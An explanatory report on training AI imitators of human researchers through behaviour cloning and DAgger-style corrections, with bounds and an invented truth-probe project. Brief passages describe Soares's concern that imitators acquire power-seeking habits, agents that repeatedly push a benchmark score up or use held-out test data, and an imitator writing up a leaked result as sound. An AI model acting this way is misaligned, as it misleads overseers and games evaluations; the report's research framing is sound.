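# Training AI imitators of researchers by having researchers correct the model's own projects

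## Imitating researchers, and how small errors grow over a project

Imitation learning trains a model to act by copying an expert's recorded decisions. Engineers have long used it for robots and self-driving cars, and language model developers now use it to train agents that find and fix software bugs. Some people in AI safety want to use it to copy how human researchers work, including which experiment they run next, which results they distrust, and when they drop an idea. In this report, "the imitator" is the model being trained, and "the researcher" is the human expert whose decisions it should reproduce.

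Research projects are long, and each step builds on earlier ones. Even an imitator with a low error rate occasionally makes a small mistake, which changes the project and forces the imitator to continue from a situation its training examples never covered. Roboticists met this problem long ago, and they usually address it by having the expert correct the learner's own attempts.

### Why copy a researcher

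Imitating researchers is attractive partly because it could increase the amount of research done. In *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen (2019) gave two reasons for optimism about software that reproduces human behaviour: it could run much faster than a person thinks, and there could be very many copies of it. Alignment research, the work of making AI systems act as people intend, could use both the speed and the copies. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues say the field has far more exciting directions than researchers to work on them.

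Wyeth (2025), in *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment*, argues that a faithful model of a person already contains that person's values, so running the model faster would produce an alignment researcher people have reason to trust. Wyeth adds that the model must keep acting as the person would in new situations and over long runs. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, examine six published arguments that advanced imitators of humans could cause extinction, and explain why they think those arguments are mistaken.

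In *Preparing for AI assisted alignment research we need data*, a Google engineer urged alignment researchers to record how they work, through document edit histories, screen recordings, meetings and spoken commentary, so that later models could learn from the process as well as from finished papers. The engineer conceded that such imitators would probably level off at or below human ability, so any advantage over human researchers would have to come from their speed and numbers.

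Research can also be automated without copying people, and on some tasks other methods clearly work better. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes Claude agents that worked on deceptive behaviour in a small model and closed, on average, 85% of the gap to a perfect benchmark score. Six experienced safety researchers averaged 20% under the same rules. But the agents had a score to raise, and in one run they made more than 150 attempts to raise it. A lot of research has no such score. Deciding whether a question deserves a month of work, or whether a surprising result is an artefact, takes judgement, and a good researcher's decisions are an obvious thing to learn it from.

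Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that training would produce a faithful copy of a researcher. Karnofsky's *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* summarizes an exchange that began in late 2022, in which both men agree that a fully faithful imitation of an alignment researcher should be safe. Soares worries about the hard points in research, where no plan or earlier example tells the researcher what to do next. He argues that to predict her there, a model needs general goal-seeking habits: removing obstacles, gaining resources and options, and reconsidering its own aims. He expects a model to pick up those habits well before it reliably avoids dangerous actions. Without them, he thinks, a model would wander without direction, making moves that only superficially resemble the researcher's, such as decoding a network's first neuron again after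 she has finished decoding all of them. Karnofsky thinks the dangerous outcome is possible but much less likely than Soares thinks it is. Soares put his confidence at about 85%.

An AI that imitates researchers can go wrong on ordinary projects as well as in frontier research, because its own mistakes can lead it into unfamiliar situations.

### A project of fifty decisions

Take an invented project. A researcher wants to know whether a truth probe survives fine-tuning. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations; hers sorts true statements from false ones. Fine-tuning is a further round of training, and it may shift the activations enough to make the probe useless. Counting only the choices that shape the result, the project takes about 50 decisions:

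- 1 to 8: settle the question and pick a model
- 9 to 16: write 1,000 statements with five paraphrases each, and divide them into a training set and a test set
- 17 to 26: train the probe and test it
- 27 to 40: fine-tune the model and test the probe again
- 41 to 50: check the finding and write it up

The *state* at decision 12 is everything known so far: the question, the notes, the code, any results and the record of the first eleven steps. The *decision* is what the researcher does next. At decision 12 she puts all the paraphrases of a statement on the same side of the split, because otherwise the probe could score well on the test by remembering statements from training. The whole sequence of states and decisions, from 1 to 50, is a *trajectory*. A trajectory that the researcher produces entirely herself is a *demonstration*.

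One demonstration therefore yields 50 state-decision pairs, and twenty demonstrations of similar projects yield a thousand. *Behaviour cloning* is supervised training on these pairs alone. The training program gives the imitator a state, compares its decision with the researcher's, and adjusts the imitator to bring the two closer.

Now suppose the imitator runs the project by itself, which is called a *rollout*. At decision 12 it shuffles all the sentences and splits them at random, so paraphrases of the same statement land in both the training and test sets. At decision 18 the probe's test accuracy is 97%, where a clean split would have given 81%. The researcher would suspect a leak, but her demonstrations contain no examples of leaked test sets because she never made one. In her demonstrations, good scores are followed by a move to the next stage, so the imitator moves on. By decision 50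 it has written up the probe as robust when it is not.

### Covariate shift and the quadratic bound

*Covariate shift* is the gap between the states in an imitator's training data and the states it reaches when it acts. An image classifier rarely has this form of the problem, because its guess about one photograph doesn't affect the next photograph. In a project, every decision helps produce the next state, so a model can match the researcher closely in the states she reached and still do badly in the states it reaches itself.

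Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard statement of how badly, restating a theorem that Ross and Bagnell had published a year earlier. Let T be the number of decisions, and let each decision cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (a complete failure). Write J(π\*) for the researcher's expected total cost and J(π) for the imitator's. Let ε be the imitator's error rate on the researcher's states, meaning how often it decides differently from her there. Then

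J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + T²ε.

The square comes from multiplying the expected number of errors by the number of decisions each error can spoil. The imitator makes Tε errors on average along the researcher's path. Each error can, at worst, spoil all the decisions that follow, of which there are at most T. The expected number of extra bad decisions is therefore at most T × Tε, or T²ε.

If the probe project has T = 50 and ε = 0.02, the imitator agrees with the researcher on 98% of her states. The expected number of errors is 50 × 0.02 = 1, and the bound is 50 × 1 = 50. Failing at every step would also give 50, so the theorem guarantees nothing here. If errors are independent and occur at a constant rate, the chance of a project with no errors is 0.98^50, or about 36%.

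This is a worst case, and most of the difference between the two figures depends on what happens after an error. An imitator that recovers by the very next decision fails, on average, at one decision in 50, but if the first error ruins every later decision, the expected number of failures rises to about 19. Ross and colleagues point to a sequence-prediction problem, due to Kääriäinen, where mistakes grow with the square of the length while ε is small, and its formula gives about 15 mistakes at these values. Quadratic growth is therefore possible but not the rule, and newer analysis softens the bound itself. ε can also overstate how often the imitator is wrong, because it counts every departure from the demonstrated choice as an error, even though two researchers can make different choices at the same point and both be right.

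Even without the theorem, a small error rate matters more the longer the project. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same power formula. With accuracy p at each step, a model can complete about ln(s)/ln(p) steps with probability s. At 98% accuracy, it has an even chance of making about 35 decisions without an error, and at 99%, about 69. The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant over the task and that the model never corrects itself, but the paper shows that neither assumption holds for real models.

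### Drift in trained coding agents

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, measured covariate shift in agents that repair software. They trained two student models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, by behaviour cloning on trajectories from a teacher, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They generated 50 rollouts from each model on ten randomly chosen problems. At every turn (one action by the agent and the environment's response), they used an embedding model to convert the entire history so far into a list of 4,096 numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers. They then fitted one Gaussian (a bell-shaped distribution) to the student's embedded histories at that turn and another to the teacher's, and computed the Fréchet distance between the two. This distance grows as the centres of the distributions move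 apart or their shapes come to differ.

The distance between the student and teacher trajectories dipped briefly until about turn 10, climbed sharply until turn 30, and then kept rising steadily. Because trajectories might spread out over time regardless of what produces them, the team compared random subsets of the teacher's own trajectories with one another as a baseline. That distance stayed very low. Lauffer, in *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*, describes the drift of the two students as very similar despite their different sizes.

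The measurement shows that cloned agents end up in histories their teacher does not produce, and that the gap widens as runs get longer. The gap is not a count of mistakes, since an agent that fixes a bug in a different but sound way also moves away from its teacher, as Lauffer acknowledges. Each Gaussian is based on only ten rollouts, so the upward trend is more reliable than any single value. The teacher is also a language model, not a human researcher, and a research project has less clearly defined goals than fixing a bug with a test suite.

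### Mistakes that stay in the record

A mistake can cause trouble by putting the imitator in an unfamiliar state. The mistake also stays in the notes and code that the imitator reads before its next decision, and several experiments suggest that this is harmful in itself.

Sinha and colleagues tested it with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a dictionary that assigns numbers to five-letter words, and on each turn it must add a new word's number to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did. Even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which were nearly perfect after an error-free history, did worse after a faulty one. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They suggest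 that it happens because models are trained to predict the likely continuation of their context, and a history full of errors is likely to continue with another error.

"Thinking" models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, did not show the effect. The accuracy of the Qwen3 models with thinking switched on held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong.

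That result does not hold generally. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that seeing failed solutions can make reasoning models less accurate. They gave 11 models hard questions along with one or two failed solutions, and told them to check each draft before writing their own. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. On 13 problems from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, a single wrong draft lowered the accuracy of the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B from 52% to 19%, and that of GPT-5 from 88% to 82%. Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not restore performance on most tasks.

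Most of those drafts came from other models, so they show how errors in general influence a model, not how its own errors do. In one test, GPT-OSS-20B got gradually worse as it repeatedly revised its own previous attempt, while a majority vote over independent attempts got better.

The two papers are probably compatible. The histories in the running-total task held only answers, which a thinking model can ignore while it works out the next sum. Cheng and colleagues supplied worked solutions, which contain reasoning that a model can adopt. A project record is much more like a worked solution. The imitator cannot discard its notes and code at decision 19 and start again, and the 97% in the results file looks like a success. It is less clear how much this matters for the strongest models, since both papers tested models from 2025 or earlier and the better ones were affected less.

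The 36% figure is the chance of never making a first mistake, so it stays the same even if one error leads to others. Those further errors make the other 64% of projects worse, and more demonstrations by a careful researcher would contain few examples of recovering from them. The remedy Ross and colleagues introduced, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), is to let the imitator run the project, ask the researcher what should be done at the states it reached, and retrain the imitator on her answers together with the data already collected.

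## The correction loop, step by step

DAgger trains an imitator on states from the imitator's own rollouts. Ross and colleagues tried it on a racing game, a platform game and handwriting recognition, but it needs only a learner that can act, an expert who can say what to do in the states the learner reaches, and a supervised learning algorithm.

### The algorithm

Forward training, an older method, applies the same idea more literally by training a separate imitator for each decision, in order (Ross and Bagnell, 2010, *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*). The probe project would need 50 imitators. The first learns decision 1 from the researcher. It then acts, she labels the resulting states, and the second learns decision 2 from those labels. The twelfth therefore trains on the states that the first eleven produce, which are the states it will face in use. But the system can't be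 used until all 50 are trained, and real projects have no fixed number of decisions.

DAgger trains one imitator for every decision, and improves it in rounds:

1. The researcher carries out some projects herself. Her state-decision pairs form the dataset, and the training program fits a first imitator to them.
2. The imitator runs new projects by itself.
3. The researcher goes through every state in those rollouts and writes down the decision she would make there.
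4. The new pairs join the dataset, which keeps all the old ones.
5. The training program fits a new imitator to the whole dataset, and the loop returns to step 2.

At the end, the team keeps whichever imitator does best on validation projects. It may not be the last one.

In the basic version, the researcher's answers in step 3 don't affect the rollout. The project follows the imitator's decisions, so if the imitator makes a mistake at decision 12, she still has to say what to do at decisions 13 to 50 of a damaged project. Many of her answers will agree with the imitator's, and those enter the dataset too.

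In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a person supplied the steering labels, about 1,000 per lap. Adding more laps of demonstrations did not make the kart fall off the track less often, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained few recoveries. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds and never did after 15.

Ross and colleagues also let the expert act part of the time. In round i, the policy that runs the project is

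π_i = β_i π\* + (1 − β_i) π̂_i,

where π\* is the researcher, π̂_i is the current imitator and β_i is the probability that the researcher's choice, not the imitator's, takes effect at any given decision. Setting β to 1 in the first round gives pure demonstrations. After that, β can drop straight to 0 or shrink gradually, for example by half each round. The theory requires its average over the rounds to approach zero.

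Mixing helps when an early imitator would otherwise waste its rollouts. In Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program, early imitators kept getting stuck against obstacles and filled the dataset with almost identical states. Halving β each round produced an average distance of 3,030 per stage, slightly more than the 2,980 with no mixing. Reducing β by only a tenth each round made learning much slower.

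Mixing the robot's actions with the expert's is awkward when the expert is human. According to *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026), constant switching between the two makes the system oscillate, and people then struggle to give useful corrections. Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, note that mixing is impossible if people label a recording after the run has ended. It is therefore also impossible when a researcher reads a finished project.

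A language model acting as the teacher can take over at any turn. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, used one to teach coding agents and lowered β only from 1.0 to 0.6. The teacher therefore still made most of the moves in the last round, and the student was trained on few long stretches of its own work.

### Three rounds on the probe project

The first imitator has trained on the thousand pairs from the researcher's twenty demonstrations. Suppose that in each round the imitator runs ten more such projects, on different models and subjects, and the researcher answers at all 50 states of each, adding 500 pairs per round. The story below follows one invented project per round, but the mistakes in the second and third rounds are based on real ones reported in *Sci∏vot* (Sun, Ren et al., 2026), a benchmark of 248 cases in which senior researchers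 corrected AI agents running research projects.

In the first round, the rollout goes wrong as before, with the random split at decision 12 and the leaked 97% score at decision 18. The researcher reads the record afterwards. At state 12 she writes that all five paraphrases of a statement belong on the same side of the split. At state 13 the bad split already exists, so she writes that the next step is to rebuild it before training anything, which she never needed to do in a demonstration. At state 18 she writes that 97% is too high for a probe like this, and that the next step is to look for test sentences whose paraphrases are in the training set. Nearly everything after that depends on the leaked score, so she repeatedly gives much the same answer, which is to go back and redo the test. All 50 answers go into the dataset, including those for the eleven states before the mistake, where she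 mostly agreed with the imitator.

The retrained imitator keeps paraphrases together. In the second round its probe scores 81%, a sound result, and it goes on to fine-tune the model. At decision 33 it tests the probe again and gets exactly 50%, the score for guessing. It trusts its own notes, which list the test script as already checked, so it concludes that fine-tuning has destroyed the probe and plans to repeat the experiment on a larger model. At state 34 the researcher writes: keep this model, and run the same script on the version from before fine-tuning. If the score there isn't 81%, the script is broken.

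In the real case, a small language model had scored zero on a set of 480 coding questions, and the agent proposed switching to a bigger one. A project note had wrongly ruled out a fault in the evaluation. The senior researcher kept the small model, and a later audit found that the scoring program had skipped the step that extracts answers from the model's text. Regrading the same outputs showed 70 correct answers.

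The second round could also expose a side effect of the first. The imitator has now trained on many answers where the next step was to look for leaks, so in some of its other projects it looks for them even when the split is clean and the score is ordinary. In those cases, the researcher writes that it should carry on. Labelling these ordinary states is worth her time because the imitator learns from the labels when a check is unnecessary.

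By the third round, the imitator tries the script on the original model, finds that it returns 50% there too, and repairs it. The fine-tuned model's probe then scores 78%. To see whether this holds for other training data, the imitator launches 40 fine-tuning runs at once, using a script it has just written. The researcher tells it to run two, read the output, and then start the rest. An agent in *Sci∏vot* planned a new measurement with 200 items in every cell of its results grid, even though the project had already discarded one full-size batch because of a software bug. The corrected plan started with 20 items per cell.

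After the third retraining, the imitator runs a pilot first, and its results are mostly right by the time it writes them up. Its next mistakes will probably be in the write-up. The researcher has had few chances to correct its write-ups until now, because the projects that reached that stage had little worth writing up.

Robots have shown this kind of progress. In *Pixel-UMI* (2026), robots learned to fold boxes and hang up jackets, and their average progress through the tasks rose from 7% to 51% after one round of corrections and 80% after two. Each round got the robots further into the task, so the next corrections dealt with later failures. In *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026), most of the gain came in the first round. The robot's success rate at retrieving objects from clutter rose from 67% to 87%, then to 89% and 91%,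 and the last two increases are small enough to be chance.

### The guarantee

DAgger comes with a bound on how much worse than the researcher the imitator can do. J and T mean the same as in the bound for behaviour cloning. After enough rounds, at least one of the imitators produced along the way satisfies

J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + uTε_N + O(1).

N is the number of rounds. ε_N is the lowest rate of disagreement with the researcher that any single imitator the training program could produce would have across all the states the rollouts reached in those rounds. O(1) stands for a constant that does not grow with the length of the project.

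The symbol u measures *recoverability*, which is how little one wrong decision costs if the researcher takes over straight afterwards. Write Q(s, a) for the expected cost of making decision a at state s and then letting her finish the project. Then u is the largest value of

Q(s, a) − Q(s, π\*(s))

over all decisions and all the states the imitator reaches. A small u means that mistakes are easy to repair. Later papers often write μ for the same quantity. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023), for example, defines it with rewards in place of costs and gives the extra loss as μHε, where H is the number of steps.

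In the probe project, a researcher who took over just after the random split would rebuild the split and lose one decision's worth of work. If u is 3, a single mistake wastes at most three decisions' worth of work.

The proof replaces the researcher with the imitator one decision at a time. It starts with a project the researcher runs alone. Next, the imitator makes the first decision and the researcher makes the other 49, then the imitator makes the first two, and so on until it makes all 50. Each replacement matters only if the two disagree at that state, and it then adds at most u, because the researcher finishes the project in both versions. There are T replacements and disagreements occur at rate ε, so the total is at most uTε.

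With u = 3 and T = 50, and ignoring the constant, DAgger's bound on the extra cost is 3 × 50 × 0.02 = 3 if ε_N is 0.02, and 7.5 if it is 0.05. The bound for behaviour cloning was 50 at an error rate of 0.02, and DAgger's would reach that only if ε_N were one in three. All of this improvement depends on u being small. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) notes that u can be as large as the number of steps, in which case DAgger's bound also grows with the square of the length.

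*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes how an early mistake can commit the learner to a bad branch from which even perfect decisions cannot recover. Much of a computational project can be rerun, but a spent budget or a published claim is harder to reverse.

The two error rates are also measured on different states. In the cloning bound, ε is measured on the researcher's states, which are orderly. ε_N is measured on the imitator's own states, which include leaked test sets, broken scripts and misleading notes, and the right decision there may be much harder to learn. Laskey and colleagues found signs of this when ten people taught a robot arm to push one object away from a cluster. On held-out examples, networks trained partly on corrections missed the person's chosen movement by 3.4 mm on average, compared with 2.1 mm for networks trained only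 on demonstrations. This was probably in part because the robot's own runs required awkward recoveries, such as backing up, that people rarely needed when they did the task themselves. Inconsistent labels may also have contributed. For a research imitator that agrees with the researcher on 98% of her own states, 7.5 seems a safer guess than 3.

A low error rate can also hide a ruined project, depending on how the researcher answers. Laskey and colleagues imagine a racing car that takes a muddy track when it should have taken the paved road, and then drives well on the mud. A supervisor who labels each moment on the track will agree with nearly everything the car does. Similarly, an imitator could choose a worthless question at decision 3 and investigate it well. If the researcher writes down the best next step within that investigation, the imitator disagrees with her only once in 50 decisions.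 For the mathematics to apply, she has to write down what she would do if the project were now hers, which may be to drop the question.

### What the guarantee assumes

*Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), cautions that the bound does not guarantee good performance from a finite amount of data. The bound also depends on conditions that are easier to meet in a video game than in research.

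The researcher has to be able to answer at any state the imitator reaches. In the racing game, a state is one small image and the answer is a joystick position, but in research the state is the whole project record. The records behind *Sci∏vot* contain a research idea, a proposal, progress notes, code and experimental logs, and they were too large to upload with the benchmark's questions. The senior researchers kept up by reviewing projects several times a day. A researcher who opens a project at decision 34 has to understand the first 33 decisions before she can give a useful answer.

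Spencer and colleagues consider it impractical in many settings to question experts live, partly because people must react fast and cannot feel the effect of their commands. A research project can wait while the researcher reads, but she still won't see where her suggestion would have led unless she runs it herself.

Her labels have to be consistent, because the proof compares the imitator with one fixed choice at each state. Suppose there are always two sound next steps, and she picks one of them 70% of the time and the other 30%. An imitator that always makes the same choice at a given state will disagree with her at least 30% of the time. With u = 3, the bound on the extra cost is then 45 out of a possible 50, even though the imitator never makes a bad decision. Labels that vary because she is tired or has misread the record also raise ε_N, and they teach the imitator her mistakes.

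The imitator must be able to fit the labels. Laskey and colleagues simulated a case where it couldn't. A simple robot could cross two regions, and it was four times heavier in one of them. Demonstrations stayed in the region where it was lighter, and a linear controller trained on them matched the expert. The controller trained with corrections wandered into the other region, so it had to fit a single linear rule to both and never matched the expert. A large language model can fit far more complicated behaviour than a linear rule, so capacity is probably less of a worry for research. But the theorem also assumes a strongly convex loss, which is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, and neural networks don't have one. For them, the formula is a guide to what matters, not a strict bound.

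Finally, each round has to take little time and effort, because the theory requires many of them. After N rounds, the imitators do worse on average than the best single one by an amount that shrinks roughly as 1/N. The bound multiplies that shortfall by uT, so N has to grow in proportion to uT to keep the product from growing. In the probe project uT is 150, so the theory requires on the order of 150 rounds, even with unlimited rollouts in each. With only a few rollouts per round, the basic analysis requires on the order of u²T², or 22,500.

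In practice people stop much sooner. Ross and colleagues ran 20 rounds on the racing game, and Li and colleagues ran five, with 512 software tasks in each. Even those numbers would be hard to reach with research projects, since the ones that Sun and colleagues describe ran for weeks to months. Projects within a round can run in parallel, but the rounds must run in sequence, because each needs the imitator that the previous round produced. If a project took one week and labelling took no time, five rounds would take five weeks and 150 would take nearly three years.

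Each retraining also changes which states the imitator reaches. If all ten imitator projects in the first round leaked their test sets, the researcher wrote 380 answers about states that came after the leak. By the third round, the imitator seldom reaches those states. The old answers may still help prevent a relapse, but they don't help with a new mistake, such as a script that launches 40 untested runs. She could not have written that correction in advance because the mistake had not yet appeared in any rollout.

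## When corrections teach more than further demonstrations

A team with a fixed supply of researchers' time can spend it on more demonstrations or on correcting the imitator's projects. At the same error rate, the bounds that Ross and colleagues give seem to favour corrections heavily, at 3 against 50 in the probe project. But a team chooses how much data to collect, not the error rate that results, so it needs to know how fast each kind of data reduces the loss. Theorists have reached opposite answers, mainly because some count data in whole projects and others in single decisions.

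### Paying by the project

In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra reanalyse behaviour cloning with *log loss*, the training objective that language models already use. For each demonstrated decision, the penalty is log(1/p), where p is the probability the imitator gave to the researcher's choice. Suppose she always makes the same choice in the same state, and that one of the B different imitators the training program could produce would match her exactly. Let R be the difference in total cost between the worst possible project and the best, and n the number of demonstrations. Leaving out constants, the trained imitator then satisfies

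J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + R log(B)/n.

The bound no longer contains the number of decisions, T, explicitly. R can still depend on T, since R = T if each decision can lose up to 1. In that case the bound grows in proportion to the length of the project, while the bound from the older analysis, RT log(B)/n, grows with the square of the length.

The proof compares whole projects. If the researcher and the imitator start the same project and meet the same chance events, their projects are identical until they first disagree. The chance that they disagree at some point is therefore the same in her projects as in the imitator's, and covariate shift can't increase it. The imitator loses nothing on a project without a disagreement and at most R on a project with one, so its expected loss is at most R times the chance of a disagreement. Log loss scores each demonstrated project as a whole, and training with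 it reduces that chance to a level proportional to log(B)/n, however long the projects are.

In the probe project, the chance of at least one disagreement is 64%, so this argument bounds the loss at 32, compared with 50 under the older argument. A loss of 32 is still most of a project. More usefully, doubling the number of demonstrations halves the bound at any project length.

Foster and colleagues also show that access to the expert during training doesn't improve on cloning in general. Their example is a small problem with two states, two actions and two candidate experts, in which every mistake is easy to recover from (a recoverability μ of 1). Every algorithm loses at least a constant times T/n on some version of this problem, even if it receives the expert's answer at every state the learner visits. So if correcting a full rollout takes the expert as much effort as giving a demonstration,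 no method of correction beats cloning on every problem, though one may still do better on particular problems. One such case is a system with a separate imitator for each decision, as in forward training, where corrections replace R in the bound with μ. Modern systems nearly always train a single model for all decisions, which removes this advantage.

The experiments mostly fit the theory. When the team varied the length of a run from 50 to 500 steps on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the cloned network's shortfall did not grow, and on the game it shrank a little. The shortfall did grow with length when a small language model had to close a string of brackets in the right order, because longer strings need a more complicated expert. Research is probably closer to the bracket task, since a 50-decision project is more complicated than five 10-decision projects in a row, and copying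 the researcher through all of it takes a more capable imitator.

The theorem also assumes that the imitator can match the expert. That was probably not true in the Super Tux Kart experiment, where further demonstrations did not help. A person probably doesn't steer the same way every time the same small image appears, so a learner that sees only that image can't copy the steering exactly.

Corrections can help a great deal in such cases. Foster and colleagues give a two-step example in which the expert's first decision is very hard to predict, but the second is easy to learn from any starting point. Cloning needs a huge number of demonstrations because it has to learn the first decision. A model trained with DAgger can get the first decision wrong and learn to correct for it at the second. A researcher's choice of which model to study may be like that first decision if it depends on her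 taste and what she read that week. The steps that make the project work on any reasonable model are much more predictable.

Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* that a learner with access to the expert needs only to represent how good each decision is, which can be far simpler than representing which one she would pick. Demonstrations alone are not enough for this in general. Their algorithm, OVI, still asks the expert only what she would do, and infers the values from her answers. They tested it on four simple control tasks, where the expert was a network with 64 units per layer and the learners had between 2 and 64. Cloning and DAgger did well at 64 but got worse as the learner shrank, while OVI did well even at the smallest size. Corrections were therefore not sufficient by themselves, since DAgger also received them but used them to copy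 the expert's choices. If language models turn out to be unable to represent a good researcher's decisions, a team may need to change the training method as well as the data.

### Paying by the decision

A researcher who corrects a rollout doesn't have to answer at all 50 states. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, analyse a version of DAgger called STAGGER that asks for one answer at a time. The current imitator runs a project, the program picks one state from it at random, the expert says what she would do there, and the imitator updates before the next rollout. After N answers, the loss is at most about

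μT log(B)/N.

To compare this with cloning, let C be the price of one correction divided by the price of one demonstrated decision. Li and Zhang expect it to be at least 1. The money for N corrections would buy CN demonstrated decisions, or CN/T complete demonstrations. Putting that number into the cloning bound gives RT log(B)/(CN). T, N and log(B) appear in both bounds and cancel, so corrections have the better guarantee when

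C < R/μ.

Li and Zhang write C ≪ R/μ, because the bounds omit constants and a narrow margin proves little.

This is compatible with the result for whole projects, because an imitator can learn much less from fifty answers about one rollout than from one answer about each of fifty rollouts. Once a test set has leaked, for example, most of the researcher's answers repeat one another. If the researcher gives one answer per rollout and the imitator is updated after each, it can learn about the leak early, and later rollouts expose other mistakes.

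Take R = 100 and C = 1.5, and suppose the team can afford ten more demonstrations of a 50-decision project. The same money buys 333 corrections, each from a different rollout. As multiples of log(B), the bounds are:

| Most that one wrong decision can cost (μ) | R/μ | Ten demonstrations | 333 corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 1.5 |
| 67 | 1.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 15 |

If a wrong decision sets the project back by at most 10, corrections are much better than demonstrations, and they would stay better until each one cost ten times as much as a demonstrated decision. If one wrong decision can ruin the project, R/μ is 1, so demonstrations are better whenever a correction costs more than a demonstrated decision (C above 1).

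The last row probably understates the value of corrections. Because μ is a worst case, it is the same for a project with 49 forgiving decisions and one ruinous one as for a project with 50 ruinous ones. But the calculation also favors corrections by leaving out the resources that rollouts use. Running 333 research projects to ask one question about each would take a lot of resources, and C has to include the effort of reading a whole project record for each answer.

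Li and Zhang tested the idea on four simulated bodies learning to move, in runs of 1,000 steps, with trained neural networks as the experts. When a correction and a demonstration were assumed to take equal effort per label (C = 1), STAGGER learned faster and more steadily than cloning. With half as many labels, it still matched or beat cloning on several tasks, although the gains were smaller on the two easier ones. The results suggest that on Walker2D, one of the harder tasks, corrections would still be worth collecting if they took three times the effort (C = 3).

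They also tried using an eighth, a quarter or half of the labels for demonstrations and the rest for corrections. When each correction used twice as much of the labeling budget as a demonstrated decision, a mixture with a well-chosen share of demonstrations generally did better than either kind of data alone.

An invented example of a cliff shows why a mixture of demonstrations and corrections can work better than either alone. The expert walks along the edge, where any wrong step is fatal. Occasionally she drifts onto a safe slope, where a wrong step leads to a rest area that she never enters herself. A walker trained only on demonstrations learns the edge but not how to leave the rest area. A walker trained only on corrections keeps falling off the cliff at first, so it collects few corrections about the rest of the edge. Demonstrations of the edge and a handful of corrections in the rest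 area are enough to match the expert. For research, this suggests demonstrating the stages where a mistake would ruin the project and correcting the model at the stages where the project can survive one.

### How recoverable a research project is

If the imitator fine-tunes the language model in the probe project with the wrong learning rate, the training curves look odd, the researcher changes one number, and the project loses one run. But suppose that, of the 1,000 statements it wrote, the false ones are nearly all longer than the true ones. The probe then learns to sort by length, and everything from decision 17 onwards relies on a measurement of the wrong thing. If nobody notices the flaw until decision 45, weeks of work are worthless, and the right correction may be to start again from decision 9 or to drop the project.

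The second mistake is easier to recover from than it sounds, because μ assumes that the researcher takes over immediately. If she reads the statements and notices the difference in length, she rewrites them and loses little. If she trusts the notes, she will train and test the probe on bad data herself, and that one decision will waste most of the project. How easily a researcher can recover from a flawed measurement therefore depends largely on whether she can see the flaw in the project record. Once the flaw is visible, each decision to carry on is a separate mistake and may waste only a day.

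Software projects have an advantage here, because a team can save every version and go back to it. *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) points out that an agent doesn't undo its changes to its environment just by changing its mind. The agents it describes can abandon a line of work, summarise what they learned from it, and resume from an earlier saved state. But if the imitator has tuned its method on the test data, restoring the old code doesn't make the test fair again, and the project needs new data. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that 23 of 135 research projects carried out by AI agents had used held-out data during development.

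Agents are often better at small repairs than at large ones. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026) lists ways an experiment can fail, including a model that stops improving, a metric too insensitive to show a difference, and a protocol that tests the wrong claim. It describes existing research agents as responding with localized trial and error. That can fix a learning rate but not a protocol that tests the wrong claim.

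In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) tested how much an agent's starting position matters. They ran each task 15 times and kept the successful and failed runs. They then started new agents partway through those runs, replaying the earlier actions to restore the files and instruments to the right state. Some agents inherited only the first one or two steps of an old run, and others inherited all but the last one or two. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, all from 2025 or earlier.

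The effect depended on the kind of task. When agents had to build a standard machine learning pipeline, starting with one or two good steps raised their success rate above normal, and starting with steps from a failed run did little harm. When they had to work out a molecule's structure from its spectra, identify dissolved ions or plan a chemical synthesis, a good start did not help, and their success rate rose only when they took over a successful run that was almost finished. The difficulty of these tasks seems to be spread throughout the investigation, so an imitator would need help at many points, not just at the start.

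In web research, early choices seem to matter more. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) labels each failed run by the earliest stage at which its error became unrecoverable. On BrowseComp, a set of hard search questions, about 78% of failures came from the exploration stage, before the agent had found a reliable direction. An early wrong turn can also waste the work that follows when running experiments, though that differs a good deal from looking up an answer.

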